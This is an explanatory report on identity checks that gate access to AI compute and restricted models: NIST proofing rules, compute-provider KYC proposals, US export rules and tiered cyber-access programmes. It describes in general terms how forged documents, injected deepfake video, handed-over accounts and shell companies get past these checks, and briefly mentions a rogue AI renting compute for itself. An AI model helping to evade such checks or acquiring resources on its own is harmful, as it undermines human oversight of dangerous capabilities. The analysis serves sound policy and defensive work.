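# Identity checks for AI access when documents, faces and voices can be forged

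## What an identity check is and which AI controls depend on one

An identity check is a procedure a seller uses to establish who a customer is before serving them. The law requires banks to run such checks, which are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks. In AI, the sellers are compute providers, which rent out computing power for building and running AI models, and AI companies, which let people use finished models over the internet. Some of these sellers already check identities, and many proposals for keeping dangerous AI from people who would misuse it would have them check more. Most checks are done remotely and rely on photographs of documents and faces. Generative AI can now forge documents, faces and voices cheaply. How much this weakens a check depends on what the check is for and how people get around it.

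### Two customers

Suppose a firm wants to rent several thousand AI chips for a few months. AI developers often rent because data centres are so expensive to build, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud*. The provider will have the firm's billing details and some basic data on its hardware use, but may not know whether the firm is a newly funded startup or a front for a company that the law forbids the provider to supply. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep records linking usage to real-world actors, verify who those actors are, and sometimes refuse service. They cite the airline industry as a precedent, since carriers must verify passengers' identities and deny boarding to some of them.

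The other customer is a security researcher who wants a model that the public cannot have. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others received it for defensive work. Since October the company has opened newer Mythos models to vetted applicants in three tiers. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a lone researcher can apply only for the lowest tier and needs a physical government ID, a phone for a live selfie and a description of the work. A penetration-testing firm, which attacks its clients' systems with their permission, can apply for a higher tier but must supply a business registration number and evidence such as an industry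 accreditation. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a similar programme as an "identity and trust-based framework".

### What providers want identity for

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* states that the company verifies identity to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. Identity serves these aims in four different ways.

An identity check lets a provider exclude people and organizations barred from its service. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains that the company asks for ID to make sure users are eligible for the service. Eligibility can depend on a sanctions list, an export rule or age. For example, OpenAI rejects anyone under 18 who applies for its restricted cyber access.

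An identity check also makes users accountable. Somebody who has shown a passport has more to lose by misusing a model, and Heim and colleagues list attribution after an incident as one benefit of keeping records. A check can do this even if it turns nobody away, as long as the name on file is correct.

Bans depend on identity too. A banned user can return within minutes if all they need is a new email address, but needing a new passport makes returning harder and more expensive.

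The last job is linking accounts that belong to the same customer. A customer can spread a large training run, or a series of suspicious questions, over many accounts so that none of them stands out. To catch this, the provider has to recognize that one person or company holds the accounts, and the customer's name hardly matters for that.

### A remote check, step by step

A detailed public rulebook for such checks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In July 2025 NIST released the fourth revision of its guidelines on digital identity, SP 800-63-4, the first major revision since 2017. Federal agencies have to follow them and anyone else may. Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, divide identity proofing into resolution (working out which single person the applicant claims to be), validation (confirming that the evidence is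 genuine and the data accurate) and verification (confirming that the evidence belongs to the applicant). With the legal screening that sellers add, a typical remote check runs roughly like this:

1. The applicant photographs a passport or driving licence. Software reads the printed data, compares them with the barcode or machine-readable strip, and looks for tampering. It also tests whether a physical document lay in front of the camera.
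2. The checker looks the data up in a source that the applicant does not control, such as the records of the authority that issued the document. The NIST rules also call for a search of death records, which can expose the use of a dead person's details.
3. The applicant takes a selfie, and software compares the face with the portrait on the document.
4. A liveness check tests whether the face belongs to a person present at that moment, either from the image alone or by asking the applicant to move.
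5. Sanctions screening compares the applicant's name with government lists of people and companies that the seller may not serve.
6. The software accepts the applicant, refuses, or passes the case to a human reviewer.

Sanctions screening checks whatever name the earlier steps produced, so an invented name passes because it appears on no list. The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues cover only whether the applicant is the person they claim to be, not who is entitled to a service. They require a notice to be sent to a validated address after a successful check, so that the victim of a stolen identity has some chance of finding out. They also forbid the older practice of verifying people by asking them about personal facts, though providers may still use such questions as an extra fraud signal.

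AI companies may hire an outside firm to run identity checks. Anthropic uses a specialist firm, Persona Identities, to run the process and hold the images. Applicants get several attempts because blurred photographs and bad light cause many failures.

### Fooling the camera and bypassing it

An attacker can attack the face and document steps in two ways. In a presentation attack, the camera works as intended but films something false, such as a mask, a printed photograph or a screen. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds prepared images into the channel between the device and the comparison software. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes how criminals pair a stolen or AI-generated document with a matching face-swapped video, then inject the video into the live check.

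Liveness checks give only limited protection against injection attacks. Temoshok and colleagues say they help somewhat, because an attacker must both get the forged video into the channel and pass the liveness test, but are not enough for every case. In their view, all remote identity proofing is in some way open to such attacks, including a live video call with a trained member of staff. They therefore require providers to look for signs that the images come from a genuine camera and to analyse the images for traces of forgery. On video calls, staff must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face.

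### How often a check may be wrong

Every identity check makes two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of fraudulent attempts that get through, and the false rejection rate is the share of honest applicants it turns away. Making a given check stricter usually lowers the first rate and raises the second.

Temoshok and colleagues set maximum error rates for identity checks. Automated document inspection may accept at most 10% of fraudulent documents and reject at most 10% of genuine ones. Face comparison may match the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and fail to match the right person at most once in 100. It may perform at most 25% worse for any demographic group than for the population as a whole. Liveness detection must let through fewer than 7% of presentation attacks.

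If the errors are independent, a system that only just meets these ceilings would pass an honest applicant on both the document inspection and the face comparison with a probability of 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%, so it could fail 11% of honest people on the first try. Among 10,000 applicants, ten of them fraudsters, it would refuse nearly 1,100 honest people. Even if it also caught all ten fraudsters, more than 99% of the people it refused would be honest. Providers offer retries and human review for this reason, but fraudsters can use the retries too. An attacker who has to get both a forged document and a mask past the system succeeds at most 0.10 × 0.07, or 0.7%, of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. Real systems should do better, because they can recognise a device that keeps coming back and the data lookup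 catches some forgeries that the image inspection misses.

The figure of one in 10,000 applies to a stranger who happens to resemble the person on the document. It is little guide to fraud, where an attacker may have prepared a likeness. The face steps also don't help when a forger has put his own face on the document, because he is alive, present and matches it. Only document inspection and the data lookup can then catch him. Providers must test their detectors for injected forgeries against the forgeries available to them and disclose the miss rate on request to the organisations that rely on them, but the guidelines set no maximum for that rate.

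### The NIST assurance levels

The guidelines assign each check an identity assurance level (IAL) based on how much confidence the result deserves. They also grade evidence as fair, strong or superior. Fair evidence includes a bank or mobile phone account. Strong evidence carries a portrait or other biometric, and its issuer works under regular public oversight. Superior evidence, such as a passport with a chip, holds data that the issuer has signed cryptographically.

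| Level | Where the check happens | Evidence | Threats it should limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Remotely or on site | One item, fair or better | Mass automated sign-ups, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | Remotely or on site | One fair and one strong item, two strong items, or one superior item | The above, plus targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents and simple deception |
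| IAL3 | On site, with a trained agent taking part in person or through a controlled kiosk | As for IAL2, plus a biometric sample that the provider keeps | The above, plus advanced forgery, theft and deception |

Of NIST's identity assurance levels, only IAL3 is designed to protect against advanced forgery, and nobody can complete it from home. A passport held up to a phone counts as strong evidence at best unless the checker verifies the digital signature on its chip, and a single piece of strong evidence is enough only for IAL1. Anthropic asks an individual for one physical ID and possibly a selfie, and does not accept digital driving licences. Under the NIST rules, this evidence would be enough only for IAL1 unless the checker also read a chip or used a second source.

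### Four questions about a customer

Talk of "verifying users" tends to merge four questions that need different evidence.

Is this a human? A liveness check tries to answer that, and a yes keeps out software that opens accounts by the thousand.

An identity check can establish whether an applicant is a distinct human who does not already hold an account. Lasting bans and controls on linked accounts depend on this, and in principle it can be established without a name. Such evidence is called proof of personhood. A conventional provider can search a new applicant's face against all the faces it has enrolled. Temoshok and colleagues allow this, provided that there is at most one false hit per 1,000 searches and a human reviews the case before any refusal.

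Screening for sanctions and tracing an attack both require knowing which specific person is involved. Documents and data lookups are meant to provide that information.

Confirming a person's identity does not show whom they act for. This is clearest with the firm renting chips, where the person who signs the contract may be honest and correctly named while somebody else decides what the chips are for. The NIST guidelines cover only natural persons, not organisations, so providers have to ask about this separately. The earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists "who the work is ultimately for" among its grounds for refusing access, along with the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or compels the customer to share them.

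Passing one part of an identity check does not settle the others. Someone who proves to be a live person may have six accounts, and someone with one account and a valid passport may be working for a person who was never checked.

### Five ways an identity control fails

The simplest failure is *an invented person*. The applicant presents a name, a document and a face that belong to nobody, or combines real and false details into a person who does not exist. NIST calls this synthetic identity fraud.

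An applicant using a *stolen identity* presents a document that names another real person. The data lookup succeeds because that person's record is genuine, so only the face comparison and the liveness check can detect the impostor.

With a *handed-over account*, a real person passes the check honestly and then gives the account to someone else, for money, as a favour or under pressure. In a variant that Temoshok and colleagues class as social engineering, a fraudster posing as an employer gets a job-seeker to submit documents or complete the check. A trained agent may notice fear or confusion in a victim, but a willing seller shows neither. Better forgery detection does not help, because every image is authentic.

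*A hijacked account* belongs to someone who passed the check honestly but has since lost control of the account. The remedy is a more secure login. OpenAI requires individual members of its cyber programme, now called Daybreak, to register a physical security key whose secret they cannot copy to another device; existing members had until 1 October 2026 to do so. This makes remote theft much harder, but an account holder can still share access by handing the key to someone else.

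Finally, *a company can hide its owner*. It can have a real director, a valid registration number and a physical office while its papers omit the beneficial owner, the person or parent company that ultimately controls it. The legal name, address and registration number that Anthropic asks of organisations help to establish that a company exists, but do not show who controls it.

Generative AI mainly makes it easier to pass a check as an invented person or with a stolen identity. Both used to require some skill at faking documents, and a live check also required a real person in front of the camera. Software can now produce a document image and a matching moving face, then do the same for the next account at little extra cost. However, only five of the 17 face-swapping tools that the World Economic Forum reviewed were advertised as working in real time, and only three of those as able to feed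 the result into a live check. The Forum did not test these claims. Image generators also cannot add a record to a licensing authority's database, so a good data lookup should work better against invented people than against stolen identities, which already have a record.

The other three failures depend much less on forgery. A cloned voice may help someone persuade a help desk to reset a login, which makes hijacking somewhat easier where support staff can reset logins. OpenAI's support staff can no longer do so for accounts under its strictest security setting. AI can write a shell company's website, but nominee directors and layers of holding companies hide an owner well without it. Handing over an account requires no technology. Whether cheap forgery undermines an AI restriction therefore depends largely on which of the five failures evaders exploit.

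People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. Advocates of compute checks want providers to establish who rents large numbers of chips, and on whose behalf. Supporters of verified access want to open the most capable models to people who have proved who they are and what they do, and keep stricter limits on everyone else. Proponents of cryptographic proof want to stop trusting photographs of documents and rely on credentials signed by the issuer. Those who doubt that AI controls can rely on identity would focus on controls that work the same way for every user.

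## The case for checking who rents computing power

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Few organisations need so many chips, and those that do often rent them. Egan and Heim (2023) argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that checking who rents chips is therefore a good way to find out who is building powerful AI. They want the US government to require compute providers to identify their largest customers, much as banks identify theirs, and to report any that raise concerns.

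### Why start with rented chips

The argument began with a gap in US export controls. In October 2022 the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in somebody else's data centre. Congress could have closed the gap by banning such rentals. Egan and Heim oppose a ban because they expect it to reduce US cloud firms' market share and push China towards its own suppliers. They also think rented chips are easier to control than exported ones. A provider knows how much computing power each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip or limit what its owner does with it.

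There are also domestic reasons to check customers. If officials know who rents computing power for frontier AI, they know which companies to talk to about safety and may get some warning of a jump in capability. They could also use the checks to enforce voluntary safety commitments if those ever became law. In a footnote, Egan and Heim add that providers should make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that a rogue AI system could not rent computing power for itself.

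Egan and Heim deliberately keep their proposal narrow. Smaller models can also be dangerous, and some could help with biological or chemical weapons, but the proposal leaves those to other safeguards. Checking everyone who trains a model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. The proposal also covers only the development of models and excludes inference, the running of a finished model.

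### The threshold and the file

Under the scheme, the duty starts at a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a chip performs. Egan and Heim suggest the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models in 2023, when only a handful would have qualified. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a developer of that size could afford the paperwork. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. They could lower it as better algorithms get the same result from less computation, or raise it if society becomes better able to cope with AI.

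Providers can use their billing records to work out how much computing power a customer has used, because they charge by the chip-hour and know how fast each chip is. They don't need to look at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggest alerts at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the provider can check the customer's identity before the customer reaches it. A customer who reached it unchecked would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because orders this large usually go through a sales team and chips are scarce enough that customers have to book ahead. Most customers should fall either far below the threshold or well above it.

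For a customer above the threshold, the provider would collect:

- the company's name, legal form, registered address, tax number, proof of incorporation and governing documents
- the names of its directors, senior managers and board members
- the full name, aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of key staff and every beneficial owner
- a broad statement of what the computing power is for, and details of anyone to whom the customer will sublet it.

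The provider would then check these details against government registries at home and abroad. Egan and Heim define a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. They take this definition from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency.

Providers would report customers who match a high-risk profile to the government. The clearest warning sign is a name on a sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that face special export restrictions. Most of the other signs are circumstantial. The owners or directors may have strong ties to a country of concern, or large amounts of data may flow to and from it. The source of the customer's money may be unclear, or the customer may want far more computing power than the leading models of the day require. Providers would also keep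 monitoring customers after the sale, for instance to spot one that said it would run a finished model but whose usage looks like training.

Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Cloud firms promise customers privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at the customer's data. But the type of cluster a customer orders and the way its chips are networked give some indication of the real use.

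Providers would record each time they granted or refused computing power above the threshold, so that investigators could consult the records later. They would also share information with one another to catch customers who split an order among several providers. US competition law may restrict such exchanges, so Egan and Heim ask for official guidance and suggest a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two firms learn which entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest.

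The history of banking made Egan and Heim wary of rules that nobody enforces. US regulators neglected the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and compliance stayed low until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. After that, customers also evaded the rules more. Egan and Heim want meaningful penalties, and possibly rewards for whistleblowers. They also suggest that officials investigate customers themselves, which is realistic if there are only a few dozen customers.

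### Why identifying these customers looks feasible

Heim and colleagues considered the idea the following year and concluded that identity verification "appears feasible" for customers at this scale. Providers already collect names, bank details, tax identifiers, government IDs and the locations from which customers connect. More importantly, because so few customers rent this much computing power, a provider can check each one far more thoroughly than an online service could check a new user. Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that financial firms carry out on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the client or its owners.

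Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the information they give about themselves, and that intelligence reports may be the minimum needed to identify a well-funded customer who is trying to hide. Billing data are much more reliable, because the hardware a customer orders and the hours it runs are rated as very hard or impossible to falsify. A provider can therefore be sure that a customer used 5,000 chips for three months but be wrong about who that customer was.

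Some providers also have a stake in the customers they would be checking. Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI, for example, and Amazon to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues worry that such pairs have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and call for extra outside scrutiny. They would apply the rules to companies that train models on their own chips too, so that no company could avoid them by calling the work internal.

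### From cloud accounts to chip licences

The US government first tried to regulate cloud accounts directly. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers, to combat hacking. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement that US providers report foreigners who used their services to train very large models. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to implement both orders.

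According to Heim and colleagues, the proposal would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to verify all foreign customers, however little they rented, using a risk-based procedure that extended to beneficial owners. It would also have required them to report any foreign customer who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The proposal did not cover US customers, although Heim and colleagues think domestic developers may also pose significant risks. Critics said that checking every foreign customer would do little against hackers and would harm privacy and the competitiveness of US cloud firms. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. His own 2021 order remained in force, but the rules that followed relied on export law instead.

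The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had previously presumed that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets a series of conditions. One is that the buyer must run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users located in China, Russia, Iran or five other jurisdictions, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of them.

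This requires a data centre in China to screen its own customers for a foreign government. BIS can read the description of the procedures and the list of names, and it reserves the right to confirm what applicants certify. But the arrangement still depends heavily on the data centre, a buyer with little reason to screen carefully.

A legal obstacle remained for data centres elsewhere because BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud is not subject to export controls. A data centre could therefore serve customers in places where shipping the chips required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give Commerce explicit power to control remote access as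 it controls exports. The rule BIS issued in November works without that power because its restriction applies to the chips in the data centre.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means it applies while the agency is still collecting comments. Its central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the seller knows they are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The bureau decides on applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use.

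The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese, wherever its staff and servers are.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip capacity. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The rule is less clear about whose use counts towards the total. Its introduction refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster write of an aggregate provided to "companies" and expect the industry to comment on how the total is calculated. If all covered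 customers count together, a Chinese company cannot stay under the limit by dividing its order among several Chinese subsidiaries at the same data centre.

Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Officials can infer it when someone consciously disregards or wilfully avoids the facts, so a seller can't protect itself by never asking. BIS also expects data centres, chip exporters and foundries to carry out thorough due diligence, including checking whether anyone in the covered countries owns or controls a customer, even through intermediaries. A provider that did all this and was still fooled by excellent forgeries would have a much better defence than one that filed the customer's documents without reading them.

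A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving covered customers above the limit after the chips arrive, even if its operator had no part in the original sale. One that was already doing so before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster add that BIS's claims about whether such arrangements were lawful in the past are contestable.

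The rule appears to leave out data centres inside the US. Under the export regulations, a "transfer" takes place within a foreign country, so a data centre in Virginia that buys its chips in the US neither exports nor transfers anything. The 2024 proposal would have covered that data centre's foreign customers.

The rule also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files reports. A dishonest buyer might therefore want to falsely claim a US parent as well as hide a Chinese one.

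### What 12,000,000 means in chips

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, for years a standard chip for training AI, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Its TPP is the same for eight-bit arithmetic, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. About 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, reach a combined TPP of 12,000,000. The newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so 334 of them reach the same total.

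That is a small cluster by frontier standards. If the chips run at 34% of peak speed, as Heim and colleagues assume, 760 H100s perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The reporting threshold in the 2024 proposal was 50 times as high, and the cluster would need more than 12 years to reach it. Egan and Heim count the total computation a customer uses, while section 744.24 limits how much capacity the customer can use at once. Somebody who rents 700 H100s indefinitely would never cross the November threshold but would eventually cross a cumulative one.

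The lower threshold catches more of the customers BIS worries about, but it also weakens the argument that checks are feasible. Heim and colleagues had in mind a handful of customers, each worth an expensive investigation, but many more companies rent several hundred chips. Only customers with the wrong headquarters or parent company count towards the limit, but a data centre has to check all of its sizeable customers to find out which ones do.

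### Rules outside the US

Other governments have few rules that closely match these duties. The EU's AI Act also uses a compute threshold, requiring a company to notify the European Commission if its model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but it does not require the firm that rented out the chips to check who the company is. In 2023 Egan and Heim found the UK interested in measuring compute but wary of new burdens on business. China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators since 2017 to collect users' real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration. The law is meant to tie online activity to a person, and does not single out customers who rent computing power at frontier scale.

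Some governments may simply circulate the names of companies to refuse. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia has advised its data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies, including Megaspeed of Singapore. Such a list stops working if a company on it trades under another name.

Egan and Heim feared that strict rules in one country would drive customers to countries with looser rules. They suggested an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, with access to US chips as leverage over countries that stay out. BIS now uses some of that leverage by watching for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and listing import restrictions and tighter chip licensing among the possible consequences.

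### What a forger gains with a large customer

Renting 760 H100s for 90 days costs about $3.3 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A customer who spends that much normally negotiates a contract and pays from a company bank account, so a bank has checked it too. A generated selfie would help with only a small part of this process, and a front company with an honest director does not need one. The main concern here is therefore that an identity check will miss a hidden owner. Investigators have documented such evasion through shell companies and foreign data centres.

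If five people each hold 20% of a company on behalf of somebody else, no shareholder reaches the 25% threshold. The hidden owner still meets the other half of FinCEN's definition, substantial control, but no register records a private agreement among six people. Section 744.24 tests for a parent company instead. A Singapore company owned by a private individual in Shanghai has none, so the licence requirement may not cover it, even though the due diligence that BIS demands should reveal the owner.

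Public records have become less useful since Egan and Heim made their proposal. They hoped that a US register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would make shell companies harder to use, though they expected determined actors to keep trying. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the US, so the register no longer helps identify who owns a Delaware shell company. Banks still collect owners' details when a company opens an account, and WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a plan to change how often they must do this. A compute provider can ask a customer for the same details but has no general right to check them against the bank's records.

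Even if a provider identifies the owner, the law may not require it to act. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. It suspended the change that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, those restrictions do not apply to a listed company's unlisted subsidiary unless another rule, such as the parent-company test, covers it.

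All this supports the view that forged faces matter little at this scale, but it does not show that compute checks work. Egan and Heim do not estimate how often an investigation would find an owner determined to stay hidden, and they draw on the experience of banks, which have had persistent trouble with shell companies.

### Small rentals, resellers and company papers

Forgery matters more as the rentals get smaller. A company that wants 7,500 H100s could rent 750 from each of ten unlinked data centres and stay under the November threshold at every one. Splitting the chips up this way is a real handicap for a single large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and developers want them in one well-connected cluster. But it is only a small handicap for running many copies of a finished model or hundreds of small experiments.

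A customer could also train a model in stages, moving from one provider to the next before the total at any of them looks large. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure the rate of use as well as the total, since a cluster big enough for frontier training stands out even if the customer leaves after two weeks. Comparing customer lists helps only if the accounts share a name or some other identifier, and generated documents and faces make it easier to open many small accounts online under different invented names. A provider would have to link the accounts by payment, device or pattern of use, or rely on controls that don't depend on names, such as limits built into the chips.

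Large contracts have the same weakness when the customer is a reseller. A reseller may pass every check honestly, rent 5,000 chips and sublet them in small lots to customers the provider never sees. Egan and Heim want providers to investigate subletting, the 2024 proposal would have applied to foreign resellers, and section 744.24 covers "direct or indirect access". In practice, though, the provider depends on the reseller's own checks, which may be no more than a photographed passport and a selfie.

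Forged company papers are a threat at any size. A provider should be able to catch a fake certificate of incorporation by checking the official register directly. But no public register covers bank statements, board minutes, letters about the source of funds or declarations of intended use, and language models and image generators can now produce convincing fakes of them all. To check these, the provider has to contact the supposed issuer, using contact details that did not come from the customer.

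Registers can also contain false entries. Since November 2025, new company directors in the UK have had to verify their identity for the official register, which they can do with a phone app that scans their face and an identity document. A forger who gets past that check is listed under a false identity, and a compute provider that looks up the company will find that the forger's details match the register.

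## The case for giving verified people access to the most capable models

Checks on chip rentals concern the companies that build AI models. People who use a finished model usually reach it through its developer's website or API, which lets their own software send requests to the model, so the developer can decide who gets access and what each user may do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reserve some advanced cybersecurity capabilities for customers they have vetted, and OpenAI and Anthropic do the same in biology.

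### Keeping the model on the developer's servers

The argument for this approach is older than the programmes. Debate about releasing AI models used to centre on what information developers should publish or withhold. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, asked instead how developers could let people use a model without giving it to them. Anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it, but a developer can keep the file and still let people use the model in certain ways.

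Publishing only part of a model works badly. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users could do nothing with the chatbot unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane concludes that no level of disclosure gives people enough know-how for good uses without also giving them enough for bad ones. A developer also can't take back a released file or stop recipients from passing it on.

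A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, block those who break the rules, limit queries and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Users can't retrain the model to remove its safeguards, because they never have a copy of it. The developer can also treat users differently, and Shevlane mentions tiered access for different types of user. He points out that a developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could vet users and turn away those who want a diagnostic tool, instead of removing medicine from the training data.

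The obvious objection is that this gives AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that open release doesn't share out power in the way people assume, because it lets each user use the technology but gives nobody a say over how others use it. That is a fair point about open release, but governments and independent bodies have been slow to set such rules. Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves whom to admit to their programmes, although the US government helps review applications for Anthropic's highest cybersecurity tier and helps run Anthropic's biology programme.

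### Why refusing everyone is costly

A request for help with security work often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or from someone who wants to exploit them. If a model refuses the request to stop an attacker, it will also refuse programmers who want to fix their code.

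Penetration testers lose the most without access to the most capable models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, completed 95.0%. The test measures how often a model complies, not how much defenders gain. OpenAI gives some evidence of a gain from its own use of the model, which found two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined. OpenAI reported them, and Google issued a fix.

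Strict safeguards also make models less useful to people who don't work in security. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. During testing, Fable's safeguards sent cybersecurity tasks to an older model, which probably explains the gap.

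OpenAI also argues that timing matters, because it expects other developers to release many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If attackers will soon have such tools anyway, refusing everyone only delays them and deprives defenders of a head start in fixing their software. In April 2026 OpenAI announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

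A hypothetical example shows why companies end up with several tiers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are attackers and the rest are defenders, and a check passes 10% of the attackers and wrongly refuses 10% of the defenders. The developer would then serve 8,910 defenders and ten attackers. Opening the model would do more good than harm as long as the average attacker did less than 891 times as much harm as the average defender did good. With no check, the developer would serve 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers, and the limit would fall to 99 times. The more harm a capability could do, the stricter the check has to be before release makes sense. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that an attacker who is turned away can't get the same capability elsewhere.

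### From account checks to trusted access

The first checks had more modest aims. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations that use its API for a government ID before they could use some advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under the tighter rules now in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, one person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may compare a business's details with official registration or tax records. These checks make it harder to return after a ban, but they don't test whether anyone has a professional need for a dangerous capability.

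Anthropic introduced ID checks on its Claude chatbot in April 2026. A spokesperson said the checks applied to a small number of cases that showed signs of fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic now also requires identity verification to join its Cyber Verification Program.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and in August divided what it now calls Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red. Google has a programme of its own, which Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes. The main tiers now look like this:

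| Tier | Who can apply | What the company asks for | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | From individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware security key; from organisations, a separate review | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification and access controls | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
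| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | An identity or business check and a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming that flaws are real |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of professional testing work, and a declaration of security controls | Penetration testing and writing exploits, for up to 75 people |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Proof of authority to test critical systems, and a review involving the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers, for up to 25 people |
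| Google Fairwind | Organisations | A background check on the organisation's security history and ethical record | A Gemini model for cybersecurity, and Google's CodeMender tool for finding and fixing flaws |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't require approval for ordinary secure programming, so anyone can ask their general models to review code or help fix a known flaw. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, even for approved users.

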